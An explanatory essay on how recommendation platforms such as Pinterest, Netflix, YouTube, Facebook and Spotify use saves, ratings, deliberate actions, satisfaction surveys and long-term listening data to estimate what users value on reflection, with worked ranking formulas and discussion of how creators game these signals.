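Aspiration is harder to judge, because people can enjoy an aspiration without acting on it. Bandari, Xiang and Leskovec (2017), in *Categorizing User Sessions at Pinterest*, sorted 8.2 million visits to the site by what users did. Visits with little apparent purpose involved more aspirational or merely entertaining content, while visits with a clear purpose involved highly practical content. Someone who saves photographs of kitchens and never remodels may have only wanted to look at them, but someone who saves language lessons and never starts one probably hasn't got what they wanted.

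Nieman Lab obtained data in 2011 from Pocket, then called Read It Later, and found that most saved articles had fewer than 500 words and that people opened longer ones only slightly less often. These findings don't fit the popular image of a reading list full of long, worthy, unread articles. In *Why Longevity Matters* (2013), Mark Armstrong, who worked for Pocket, described a 25,000-word *Time* story about health care costs that reached an open rate of 50%. He was promoting a Pocket product and could pick a flattering example, but the broader data also suggest that people open many of the long articles they save.

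Subject matter seems to make more difference than length. In *Who Are the 'Most-Read' Authors?*, Krumme and Armstrong examined 47 million saves from six months of 2011. Nine of the ten most-saved authors wrote for Lifehacker, a site of practical tips. The authors whose saved stories people most often returned to included writers on sports, general news and gaming. As with crafts on Pinterest, people were keen to save instructions but less keen to open them. A feed ranked on saves would look quite different from one ranked on openings, and neither count shows which feed readers would be glad of afterwards.

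Most of this evidence is old, and much of it comes from Pocket, which had an interest in showing that people read what they saved. Pocket's owner, Mozilla, has since closed the service, citing changes in how people save and consume content, according to 9to5Mac.

Armstrong also thought open rates were the wrong thing to worry about. He wrote in reply to Malik that he returned to a fairly small portion of what he saved, but read a lot more overall than he had without the app. That is a good reason not to treat every unopened item as a failure. A person who saves ten articles, reads two and is glad of both may be better served than one who reads six straight from a feed and regrets four.

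A platform shouldn't count an unopened save as a sign of dislike, because it knows only that the person hasn't come back yet. It could learn more by occasionally showing a random sample of users something they saved a month ago, with buttons for "still want it", "finished with it" and "no longer interested". People like Malik would choose "finished with it". If someone chose "still want it" month after month but never opened the item, that would suggest an aspiration. The platform could also learn from the answers how these reasons differ by topic, which matters more for ranking than the reason behind any one save.

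### Subscriptions, stars and thumbs

Streaming companies publish little about what happens to the films on their watchlists. The nearest evidence comes from podcasts, where subscribing is somewhat like saving episodes before they exist. In *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (2022), researchers at Spotify trained one recommender on subscriptions and another on plays, and gave both to real users. Users' listening differed substantially between the two. The researchers concluded that optimizing for plays can undermine users' aspirational interests and put some kinds of show at a disadvantage. Their remedy was to balance recommendations across a user's different interests, so that they didn't depend entirely on either signal.

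Podcast subscriptions and plays are good evidence of different things. A subscription suggests that a person wants a show to be part of their life, while plays suggest what fits into a commute. Subscriptions also have some of the weaknesses of unlimited saves, because people can subscribe to far more podcasts than they have time to hear.

Netflix's ratings showed a similar gap between what people approve of and what they choose. For years the company asked members to rate titles from one to five stars. Variety reported that members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. Todd Yellin, Netflix's head of product, gave the example of a five-star documentary about unrest in Ukraine and a three-star Adam Sandler film, in Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017). Netflix gradually gave the stars less weight, and in 2017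 it replaced them with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.

Members may have been honest in both their ratings and their viewing, rather than giving aspirational ratings. Someone can think a restaurant is the best in town but go only twice a year because they rarely want a seven-course dinner. Similarly, five stars may accurately report how much a person got from a documentary, while their viewing reflects how often they are in the mood for one. A recommender needs both kinds of information. If it uses only how often people watch each kind of film, it will offer the Sandler film even on an evening when the person has the energy for the documentary about Ukraine.

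Netflix itself gave another explanation in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, which told members that stars had confused them. According to Netflix, people knew stars from shopping and review sites, where a rating goes into a public average, so they thought like critics. Thumbs were easier to understand as a way to teach the system about their own taste. This matters for any rating scale because "How good is this film?" and "Do you want more films like this?" are different questions, and a five-star scale doesn't make clear which one people should answer.

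*Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that Netflix tested thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on hundreds of thousands of users in 2016 and got 200% more ratings than with stars. That is a large gain in coverage, but it doesn't show that a thumb is better evidence of reflective interest than a star. With a single thumbs-up, users give the same rating to a film they liked well enough and one they will remember for years. Netflix has since added a double thumbs-up, which restores a little of that detail.

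Netflix prompts viewers for a thumbs rating only after they have watched a title for long enough, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). This sensibly stops people from rating films they know only by reputation. But a viewer who put a documentary on their list and never started it won't see the prompt, and neither will one who gave up after five minutes. Prompted ratings therefore come mostly from people who liked a title enough to keep watching, and can't be used to learn why the rest of a watchlist goes unwatched.

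### How creators, users and platforms can game saves

Once a ranking rewards saves, creators have a reason to end every video with "save this for later". The request takes little effort to make or follow, and it works best on people who save things and forget them. Publishers have long had similar incentives. In 2013 Pocket gave them a dashboard showing how often people saved and opened their stories, which Nieman Lab's *Pocket aims to get on publishers’ good sides* (2013) described as offering "bragging rights" over colleagues.

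Requiring a revisit makes appeals for saves less useful to creators, because it is easier to get a stranger to press a button than to come back later. But it also tempts creators to make content that viewers have to reopen. A cook could flash the ingredients on screen too fast to read, so that viewers must save the video and open it again. The video would have a perfect record of saves and revisits, but its viewers would have preferred a recipe they could read the first time. X gives posts that beg for replies no credit for those replies, and the same approach could work for saves, though a spoken appeal is much easier to spot than a deliberately awkward recipe.

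Users can distort the signal without meaning any harm. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) identified nine kinds of ordinary behavior that people deliberately use to shape what a platform recommends. For example, saving a post about woodworking to get more woodworking in the feed is a considered request and good evidence of reflective interest. But the user may never intend to open that post, and a system like Pinterest's would count the missing revisit against the post.

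People may also save things for an audience. Visitors to a public board of architecture and poetry will form an impression of its owner, and people will choose what to save accordingly. Giving private saves more weight than public ones would help a little, but it wouldn't correct for things people save to maintain a flattering view of themselves.

The platform has the most direct control over revisits, because it decides when people see their saved items again. EMARKETER's *Pinterest’s new AI-powered boards promise higher user engagement and advertising potential* describes two tabs Pinterest has introduced, one that collects all of a user's saved Pins and another that suggests products based on them. The product Pins link to retailers, according to PYMNTS's *Pinterest Launches AI Shopping Assistant and Gen AI Controls*, so bringing people back to their boards can make money. A page that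 gathers everything a person has saved is useful, but it can raise the number of revisits without improving what people save. Jiang and colleagues list notifications among the things that make it hard to tell why someone returned.

Banning reminders would be a mistake, because a message at eight on Monday evening saying that a saved documentary is ready may help a person carry out Sunday's plan. A platform could let users choose a reminder time when they save something, and separately count visits that follow prompts they didn't request. It could also withhold those unrequested prompts from a random group of users and ask both groups the next day whether they were glad of what they had watched. If the users who got prompts opened more saved items but were no happier with what they had watched, the ranking shouldn't count the extra revisits.

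## Giving deliberate actions more weight than passive viewing

Saving an item in a feed takes some thought, as do following an account, searching, writing a comment and asking to see less of something. A platform could raise the weights on these actions in its ranking score and lower the weights on actions that take no thought. This would take little extra work, because the platform already has the data.

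### Effort and intention

Effort is the time and thought an action takes. Intention is how far the person has decided what they want to see or do. Actions that take more effort often show more intention, but a person can request all of an account's future posts by following it with one tap, or spend ten minutes on a comment without requesting anything. The table lists common actions roughly from passive to deliberate.

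| Action | Effort | Intention | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching an autoplayed video | None | None needed | The person may have left the room |
| Lingering on a post | Almost none | Low | Disgust and confusion also hold attention |
| Clicking | One tap | Low | The headline may promise too much |
| Liking | One tap | Moderate | The like may be a courtesy to a friend |
| Commenting | High | Varies | The person may be furious |
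| Following | One tap | High | Interests change, and few people tidy their lists |
| Searching | Some typing | High | The search may be a one-off errand |
| Registering for an event | A form and a free evening | High | People sign up for free events and don't go |

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how deliberate different actions are. They asked 576 adults whether they usually considered each action carefully and how many seconds they thought before taking it. Answers varied widely between actions on the same platform. Self-reports are an awkward measure of automatic behavior, though, because people may barely notice it.

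### Testing whether slower choices are better evidence

The main test of the claim comes from research on prejudice. Agan and colleagues expected people to show more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones. They therefore expected a recommender trained on snap decisions to produce more prejudiced recommendations than its users want.

In their first experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films from a list of 42. Every film came with a real review under an invented name that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so any preference for reviewers of the participant's own race or gender had nothing to do with the films. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted milliseconds, while the others had 15 minutes and a calmer clock. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its reviewer was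 from their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants.

The researchers then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same set of other participants. The recommender trained on rushed choices ranked films with reviewers from the participant's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

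A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. The gap was 0.5 points for rushed participants and 0.8 for unhurried ones, and neither was significantly different from zero. Yet the recommender trained on rushed choices again showed more bias, 3.3 places compared with 1.9. Agan and colleagues point out that a model averages over many choices, which makes a small bias easier to detect, and that ranking can magnify it. This explains how a ranking can show a bias that is hard to see in the choices, but not why the recommender trained on rushed choices was more biased when the rushed choices themselves weren't. Chance differences between two small sets of training data might explain that.

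The team also audited Facebook, comparing the News Feed, where people react to friends' posts quickly, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, respondents said they put more thought into adding a friend. For the audit, 662 American users shared their screens and looked at the first 60 posts in their feed, rating how much they wanted to see each one that came from a person. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those from friends of their own race ranked about 1.2 places higher on average. The researchers detected no racial gap in friend suggestions. They found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India, with a News Feed gap of 1.1 places.

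These results fit the claim, but the two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how much thought users give them. Participants also rated friend suggestions by how familiar the person was, rather than by how much they wanted to add that person. And racial or religious bias is only one way that impulsive choices differ from what people prefer on reflection.

Agan and colleagues also propose a correction that uses the difference between a fast action and a slow one. In a simplified version, both actions reflect an item's value to the person plus some of its temptation, but the fast action contains more temptation:

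Fast score = value + a × temptation

Slow score = value + b × temptation, where a is larger than b

Estimated value = slow score − [b / (a − b)] × (fast score − slow score)

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5, so the fraction equals 1. A clip scores 8 on the fast action and 6 on the slow one, while a documentary scores 6 and 5.5. The clip scores higher on both actions, but its estimated value is 6 − 2 = 4 and the documentary's is 5.5 − 0.5 = 5. So a platform may be able to estimate what people want on reflection even if every action it records is partly impulsive. It would need survey evidence to set a and b, and the method fails if impulse affects the slow action more than the fast one.

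### What platform staff say about retention

According to Cunningham and colleagues, staff at the 2024 industry workshop broadly agreed that active engagement deserves more weight than passive engagement if the aim is long-term retention. The staff valued a long comment above a short one and a repost with added text above a bare repost. They also put a high value on bookmarking, following and registering for an event.

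This is useful testimony from people who have seen the internal data, but there is little public evidence for it. The write-up's only example is YouTube's 2012 move from clicks toward watch time. That supports the value of longer engagement, but watching is more passive than clicking, so it hardly shows that deliberate actions matter more.

The weights are also hard to estimate. People who register for events may already be a platform's keenest users, so their loyalty doesn't prove that showing everyone more events would increase retention. An experiment avoids this problem, but a platform would need many large, long experiments to compare different sets of weights. Even a perfect estimate would measure the effect on retention rather than on users' welfare.

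### The same tap can be deliberate or casual

*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* complicates any fixed ranking of actions by how deliberate they are. The paper draws on interviews with 34 people, mostly users of the Chinese apps Douyin and Xiaohongshu, and uses the term "intentional implicit feedback" for ordinary actions meant to steer a feed. Twenty participants skipped posts for this purpose, 19 ran searches, 14 clicked on posts, two used likes and two used follows.

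One participant deliberately spent longer on videos about snowboarding, a new interest, than on videos about badminton, an old one. Lingering on a video is near the passive end of the scale, but this participant used it to ask for more snowboarding. Another participant had followed 6,000 accounts, which she called "seeds" for her feed, and had no interest in remembering their names. Each of those follows is weaker evidence of interest in the particular account than a follow usually is.

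People can also act deliberately for reasons other than taste. A participant who searched for exam centers hadn't asked for a feed about exams, but she began getting posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that algorithms should infer the mental state behind an action instead of only predicting the action. Context would help. Searching for snowboarding, reading for an hour and searching again the next day is better evidence of a lasting interest than one search for an exam center. A platform could also ask a few users why they had just searched or skipped something. The interviews can't show how common each motive is, because the sample was small and young, and the interviewers asked directly about strategies for managing a feed.

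### Finding the viewing that people put up with

Viewing time is the most plentiful passive signal, so it is worth separating interested viewing from the rest. Zou and colleagues counted a view as tolerated rather than wanted if someone clicked on a video but watched a smaller share of it than they usually watch. They based this rule partly on a survey in which 88% agreed that skimming a video, or watching far less of it than usual, suggests a lack of genuine interest, though the question's wording strongly encouraged agreement.

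The video platform's ranking model had previously treated every click as a sign of interest. The researchers tried two replacements. One treated a tolerated view as if the person had never clicked. The other kept it as weak evidence of interest, giving it less weight the further the viewing fell below the person's average. They tested each version on two groups of 80,000 users for seven days.

| Treatment of tolerated views | Group | Change in next-day retention | Change in time on platform |
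|---|---|---|---|
| No interest | 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| No interest | 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Weak interest | 3 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Weak interest | 4 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Retention rose on average in all four groups, while time on the platform fell in three, as one would expect if the change removed some wasted viewing. But the daily results were noisy, ranging from −1.82% to +2.70% in the third group, so the test can't show which treatment is better. Zou and colleagues didn't measure satisfaction or regret.

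The rule is also crude. Everyone has some views below their own average, however good the recommendations are. A person who watches two minutes of a long bicycle-repair video, finds the step they needed and leaves would count as having tolerated it. The rule also detects quick disappointment better than temptation, since someone who watches 120 clips to the end and regrets the evening would appear fully interested.

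### Negative feedback

Tapping "not interested" is a fairly deliberate act. People have to interrupt their browsing to do it, and they get no social credit because nobody else sees it. It can also identify items that hold people's attention even though they don't want them.

People rarely give negative feedback, however. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. A platform can still train a model on these rare taps to predict how likely each user is to dismiss each post, then give that probability a negative weight in the ranking score. In the earlier example, a funny clip scored 0.25 and a post about housing scored 0.20. If the clip has a 2% chance of dismissal and the housing post 0.5%, a weight of −5 lowers their scores to 0.15 and 0.175, which puts the housing post first.

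Facebook tested a model of this kind, using signals such as taps on the X in the corner of a post. Cunningham and colleagues report that, compared with a control group, the survey measure of whether posts were "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, the measure of whether they helped people understand political issues rose by 3.9%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. The gains are modest, but they are better evidence about reflective interest than the retention results because users judged the posts directly.

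People can also dismiss things hastily, for instance when an article contradicts something they believe. And not dismissing something doesn't mean they approve of it. One interviewee in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* swiped past unwanted posts without marking them, because she thought too many "not interested" taps might keep a post from people who needed it.

### Effort without reflection

The main objection to weighting actions by effort is that people also put effort into angry comments, and longer comments may reflect more anger. If so, weighting comments heavily rewards the posts that provoke people most.

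Research on sharing supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Mexican news on Facebook in which angry reactions were associated with more resharing than sad, "love" or "wow" reactions. In another study they cite, people shared posts about their political opponents roughly twice as often as posts about their own side. The Decoder describes an experiment in which people with less hostile political feeds spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes, so a platform that judged feeds by activity would have rated the less hostile ones worse.

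Anger also breaks the correction proposed by Agan and colleagues. Suppose a political post is worth 3 to someone, but anger raises its score to 5 on a fast action, such as a click, and to 8 on comments. With the same settings as before, the formula estimates the post's value as 8 − (5 − 8) = 11, because it treats anger's larger effect on comments as considered interest.

Facebook shifted its ranking toward comments in 2018, but in 2021 it stopped ranking political posts higher because of predicted comments or shares. Two other platforms at the workshop also said they had modified their ranking for political and health content.

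Removing the weight for a whole topic is imprecise, because people can be angry about a post and still be glad they read it. Someone who writes a long complaint under a post about a plan to close their local library may value that post more than anything else they saw that day. A more precise approach would be to ask a random sample of commenters whether the post was worth their time, and use their answers to set a separate weight on comments for each kind of post. Comments on recipes might then get a large weight and comments on political insults none.

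### How people can game deliberate actions

Comment bait is content designed to get comments regardless of its value. A creator can ask viewers to name their home town, leave an ingredient out of a recipe so that people ask about it, or make an obvious mistake for others to correct. With the weights X published in August, raising the predicted chance of a reply from 1% to 4% adds 0.15 to a post's score. The predicted chance of a like would have to rise by 30 percentage points to add the same amount. A filter can catch "comment below" more easily than a missing ingredient, because the viewers who ask about the ingredient do want to know.

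Reports are open to a different kind of abuse. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported or dismissed posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Coordinating such reports is only useful if they affect what other people see, so the simplest protection is to let a dismissal change only the feed of the person who made it. But then the platform can't use one person's warning about spam to protect others.

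Some platforms therefore cap how much reports can count, or give each user a trust score that helps determine whether a report lowers a post's ranking immediately or goes to a human reviewer. Facebook also found that negative reactions from diverse users were a good way to identify accounts that posted low-quality content. That diversity would be harder for a coordinated group to fake. But a small minority with a genuine complaint about abuse can look much like a coordinated group.

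A platform can change how much effort an action takes. One company at the workshop increased the use of its feed controls as much as tenfold with techniques such as prompts and more visible buttons. A rise in "not interested" taps after such a redesign doesn't necessarily mean the posts have become worse. A company that wants more comments could also offer ready-made replies that people send with one tap. Its comment count would go up, but the old weight would now apply to comments that take no more thought than a like. Whenever a platform changes a button, it should survey users of the old and new designs and reset the weight to match what the action now indicates about their interest.

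## Satisfaction surveys and other delayed signals

In an item-level survey, a platform asks a user about one specific item, such as whether a video was worth their time. This takes less guesswork than inferring approval from a comment or a follow, but answers are sparse, so platforms have to predict the missing ones. At the 2024 industry workshop, five of the seven platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they already used such surveys.

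### How YouTube came to use surveys

Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommender, described in a 2021 post for YouTube how clicks can mislead it. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on several promising thumbnails, but each video shows a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to it. When the company added watch time to its recommender in 2012, views immediately fell 20%.

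In another post explaining the change, YouTube reasoned that people who watched more were happier with what they had found, so it favored videos that lengthened the whole viewing session as well as the next view. In a later post, Goodrow offered a counterexample, saying he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking.

YouTube's remedy was a measure called "valued watchtime". YouTube asks people to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five. If someone gives three stars to an hour of clips and five to a 20-minute documentary, the clips count for more in ordinary watch time, but only the documentary's 20 minutes count as valued watchtime. A model predicts the ratings that people didn't give, and engineers check its predictions against survey answers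 kept out of its training.

Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe a YouTube ranking model that predicts several such outcomes at once. The predictions share a set of small networks, called experts, and each prediction combines the experts' outputs using its own weights. This suits surveys well because the model can use patterns learned from a vast number of clicks to help predict star ratings, which are scarce.

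YouTube still uses surveys, and it sends out millions a month, according to Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*. The company's goals for its recommender are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize their long-term satisfaction. On its help page, YouTube lists satisfaction surveys among eight primary signals but says that the homepage relies mainly on watch history.

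The most recent account comes from Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, in an interview the company published in September 2026. He said that surveys help separate satisfaction from time spent, since a viewer may keep watching a video for a payoff that never comes. He also said that no signal has a fixed weight. Time spent may matter more on a television, while a like or dislike may be more informative on a phone, where tapping is easier. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* notes that he gave no supporting data and that his interviewer also works for YouTube. It also reports that YouTube removed the dislike button from Shorts, its short-video feed, in June.

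YouTube doesn't always act on survey answers. Goodrow wrote that some people may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat, but that the company still doesn't want to recommend them. It has human evaluators judge the reliability of such material and gives their judgments priority over viewers' satisfaction.

### From a few answers to a score for every video

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives one of the fullest public accounts of the procedure. Every day, Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks one question about a video the person has just watched: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers reweight the answers to correct for who received the question and who ignored it, then convert each answer to yes or no.

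They use these answers to train a small model that sits on top of the main ranking model. Its inputs include the predictions that the main model already makes about engagement, along with features of the user and the video. Its output is the probability that this person would say yes about this video. Facebook then adds that probability to the ranking score:

Ranking score = engagement terms + w × P(positive answer)

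In the earlier example, a funny clip scored 0.25 on predicted engagement and a post about housing scored 0.20. Suppose the model predicts a 40% chance of a positive answer for the clip and 70% for the housing post. With a weight of 0.2, the clip's score rises to 0.33 and the housing post's to 0.34, so the housing post ranks first.

Facebook also uses the predictions earlier, when the software gathers candidates. This matters because the final ranking can't promote a documentary that the software never fetched.

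When Facebook's previous rule of thumb labeled a video a match for a viewer's interests, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. A new model raised this to 63.2% and increased the share of real matches detected from 45.4% to 66.1%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

These are large gains for a mature product, but the test's ratings measure the same kind of judgment that the model learned to predict. They show that people saw more videos matching their interests. Someone trying to watch less celebrity gossip could still truthfully say that a gossip clip matches their interests very well.

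The model also relies heavily on behavior. It learns which likes, shares and viewing patterns go with a positive answer, so it can miss any part of satisfaction that its inputs don't reflect. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) similarly criticizes most methods for filling in missing answers because they depend on behavioral proxies, strong causal assumptions or training on old data.

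### What a weak prediction is worth

One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2² = 0.04). Such weak predictions can still be useful because a feed only has to choose well on average from a large number of candidates, which doesn't require predicting each answer accurately.

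The benefit is easy to estimate if predictions and satisfaction both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. When both are in standard deviations from their averages, the expected satisfaction for an item is the correlation times its prediction. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, so showing only the tenth of items with the highest predictions gives:

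Gain in satisfaction = 0.2 × 1.755 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations

If ratings on a five-point scale average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the average would rise to about 3.85. About 64% of the chosen items would be better than average for the user, compared with half of items picked at random. Choosing only the top hundredth, which averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, would raise the average by about 0.53.

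A real feed would gain less because its engagement terms already favor some of the same items and it wouldn't rank by the survey prediction alone. Part of the correlation may also come from differences between people. If one user gives nearly everything five stars and another gives nearly everything three, a model can predict their answers fairly well even if it can't predict which videos either of them would prefer. A feed ranks items for one person at a time, so a platform should check the correlation within each person's answers.

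Random noise in the answers has the opposite effect. People tap the wrong star or answer in a passing mood, which makes the model's correlation with their answers lower than its correlation with their actual satisfaction. If half the variation in answers were noise, the correlation with satisfaction itself would be 0.2 / √0.5 ≈ 0.28, and the gain from showing the top tenth would be about 0.50 standard deviations. This correction doesn't remove a consistent bias such as guilt, because the model learns to predict the guilt too.

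Several platforms found that the same model's accuracy also varied by subject, such as cats or politics, and by user. They suggested collecting extra answers where the predictions are worst.

### Choosing the question and the delay

Small changes in a survey question's wording can change the answers. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between answers when respondents were asked whether a post made them angry and when they were asked whether it would make people angry. Indirect questions can get around people's reluctance to admit something about themselves, but they require people to guess about strangers.

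The scale matters too. Several participants said it was hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and in practice it doesn't separate videos that were somewhat worth watching from those that were well worth it. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly positive options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Converting answers to yes or no, as Facebook does, makes training simpler but loses some of the detail a better scale would add.

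The "worth your time" question can still help remove bad material. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to this question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions on a feed of recommended videos in 18 countries. They asked one group whether a video was worth their time, another how well it matched their interests, and a third how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", a measure they called Retentive Relevance. For motivation, learning and do-it-yourself videos, answers about returning correlated more strongly with answers about worth (0.69 on average) than with answers about interests (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, they correlated more strongly with answers about interests (0.65) than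 with answers about worth (0.51). A platform that changes its survey question may therefore change which topics do well.

| Question | What it mainly measures | Where it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Was it worth your time? | Value, looking back | A decent clip and a wonderful film may get the same answer |
| Does it match your interests? | Fit with the person's tastes | Gossip that the person wants to give up |
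| Will you return for more like this? | Expected behavior | Clips that feed an unwanted habit |
| Is it good for the world? | Effects on other people | A silly joke that made the person's day |

The survey question that comes closest to measuring what people want on reflection is whether a video was "worth your time", although answers cluster at the top of the scale. A platform could reduce this clustering by asking which of two recent videos the person was more glad to have watched, since people can't give both the top answer.

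All three of Meta's questions appeared immediately after the video, with a playable thumbnail above the question so that people didn't have to rely on memory. Some platforms instead ask about the previous session when a person next opens the app. The delay gives people time to regret the session, but it also makes memory and guilt more likely to distort their answers, and the survey misses anyone who disliked the session so much that they never came back.

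### People who don't answer

A platform can choose at random whom to survey, but people decide whether to answer. Suppose it surveys 100 fans of a channel and 100 casual viewers. Among the fans, 80% are satisfied and 20% answer. Among the casual viewers, 40% are satisfied and 5% answer. The platform receives 25 answers, 18 of them positive, and concludes that 72% of viewers are satisfied, when the true figure is 60%.

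The usual correction is to weight each answer by one divided by the probability of getting it. Each fan's answer then counts as 5 and each casual viewer's as 20, so the positive answers add up to 16 × 5 + 2 × 20 = 120 out of 200, or 60%. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) used this approach at Google and improved predictions for groups with low response rates without worsening them for others. Ranking by the corrected predictions also raised satisfaction in live tests.

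Weighting works only if the people who answer resemble the people in their group who don't. Bakhshi and colleagues balanced their answers by age, region, activity and time on the platform. They also showed surveys after videos that people had skipped, so the sample wasn't limited to videos that had held someone's attention. But if annoyed people close the survey and satisfied people of the same age and activity level answer it, the result will be too favorable whatever the weights.

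Missing answers can also distort an experiment. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) warns that randomly assigning users to two versions of a product doesn't remove non-response bias, which may differ between the versions. For example, if a new feed made unhappy users leave before a survey appeared, average satisfaction among those who answered would rise.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends treating users' controls and settings as the most robust evidence of long-term value, ahead of surveys. A setting is a clearer request than a star rating, but the report acknowledges that only a fraction of users adopt controls. For everyone else, a survey with a good correction for non-response may be the best evidence available.

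### Asking people whether they will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question about returning to predict retention, and it did so better than the two alternatives, "worth your time" and "match your interests". They collected 63,708 answers between December 2024 and January 2025 and used them to predict who would return to watch videos the next day. A model that used people's past activity, their use that day and other records was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding either alternative made no significant difference. Among people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%.

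The researchers then trained a second model to predict the answer for any user and video. They left out neutral answers, which had made it harder to tell likely from unlikely. The ranking score got a fixed boost when the predicted probability was above 0.76, and lost points when it was below 0.38:

Penalty = β × (0.38 − predicted probability)

If β were 0.5, for example, a video with a probability of 0.20 would lose 0.09 points. Videos between the two thresholds kept their original scores, so the system adjusted scores only when the model was fairly confident.

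In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026), or about three extra sessions in every 10,000. Complaints changed much more, with "Not interested" taps falling by 2.6% and reports of content by 1.36%. Since people make the effort to complain about things they don't want, the drop in complaints is more encouraging evidence about reflective interest than the rise in sessions.

The question is a poor test of reflective interest. Someone who opens an app every night and wishes they didn't can honestly answer "very likely". Research cited by Zou and colleagues found that people may return from compulsion or a lack of alternatives, so a question that predicts their return will reflect these reasons as well as satisfaction. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that a next-day measure and a two-week test can't establish value over a longer period.

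Still, their results add to the limited public evidence. Several platforms at the 2024 workshop said at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. They also reported that other survey models had shown no such correlation, and that the result depended on the survey's wording and on how a company defined retention.

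### Rewards that arrive weeks later

Some evidence about a recommendation takes much longer than a day to arrive. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to, so it measures how many days a person listens to a show in the 60 days after first trying it. Its researchers call this stickiness. On a shelf of unfamiliar shows, Spotify ranks each one by:

Score = P(person tries the show) × expected listening days if they try it

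A show with a 10% chance of a trial and 2.5 expected days scores 0.25. One with a 6% chance and 5.2 expected days scores 0.31, so it ranks higher even though fewer people would try it.

A new podcast has no 60-day record, and waiting for one would mean two months of uninformed recommendations. Spotify could instead use a quick substitute, such as whether people return the next day, but shows that do well on day two aren't always the ones people stay with. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, found a way to use everything that has happened so far. In statistics, a bandit problem is one where somebody has to learn which option is best while already choosing among the options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Their method works in four steps:

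1. The software studies complete listening records for older shows and learns how listening on early days relates to listening later.
2. It gives each new show a starting estimate based on those records, with a range of uncertainty.
3. Every day, it updates the estimate with whatever part of the new listeners' 60 days has passed.
4. For each recommendation, it draws one plausible value at random from every show's range and picks the show with the highest draw.

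The random draws, known as Thompson sampling, give shows with uncertain estimates a chance to be recommended. As evidence builds up, the ranges narrow and weak shows stop being picked.

A simplified version of the update uses one number per show. Suppose new shows average 3.5 listening days with a standard deviation of 1.5, and early listening to one show suggests 6 days with a standard error of 1. The new evidence gets a weight of 1.5² / (1.5² + 1²) = 0.69, so the estimate moves to 3.5 + 0.69 × 2.5 ≈ 5.2 days. The real method updates all the days together, so listening in the first week also changes the forecast for the eighth week.

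In data that included 8.77 million listening records, about 10 days of activity accounted for more than half of the variation in a person's 60-day total. In simulations, a version that used only day-two returns kept pace for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on a few shows that weren't the best.

A follow-up by Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), also called *Impatient Bandits*, reports a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of Spotify users. The control group's ranking system already aimed at 60-day listening but waited for complete records. For recently released shows, the new method increased listening days per recommendation shown by more than 50%. Across all shows on the shelf, the increase was 7%, but slightly fewer people tried a new show. Spotify left out the random draws in this test, so the gain came from better forecasts rather than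 deliberate exploration. Spotify has since adopted the forecasting method for podcast recommendations.

Spotify's researchers say they want to encourage listening habits, but the measure doesn't distinguish a habit that someone values from one they would like to drop. Counting days also favors frequent shows. A daily news podcast can get 60 listening days, while a six-part documentary may get six, even from someone who loved every episode.

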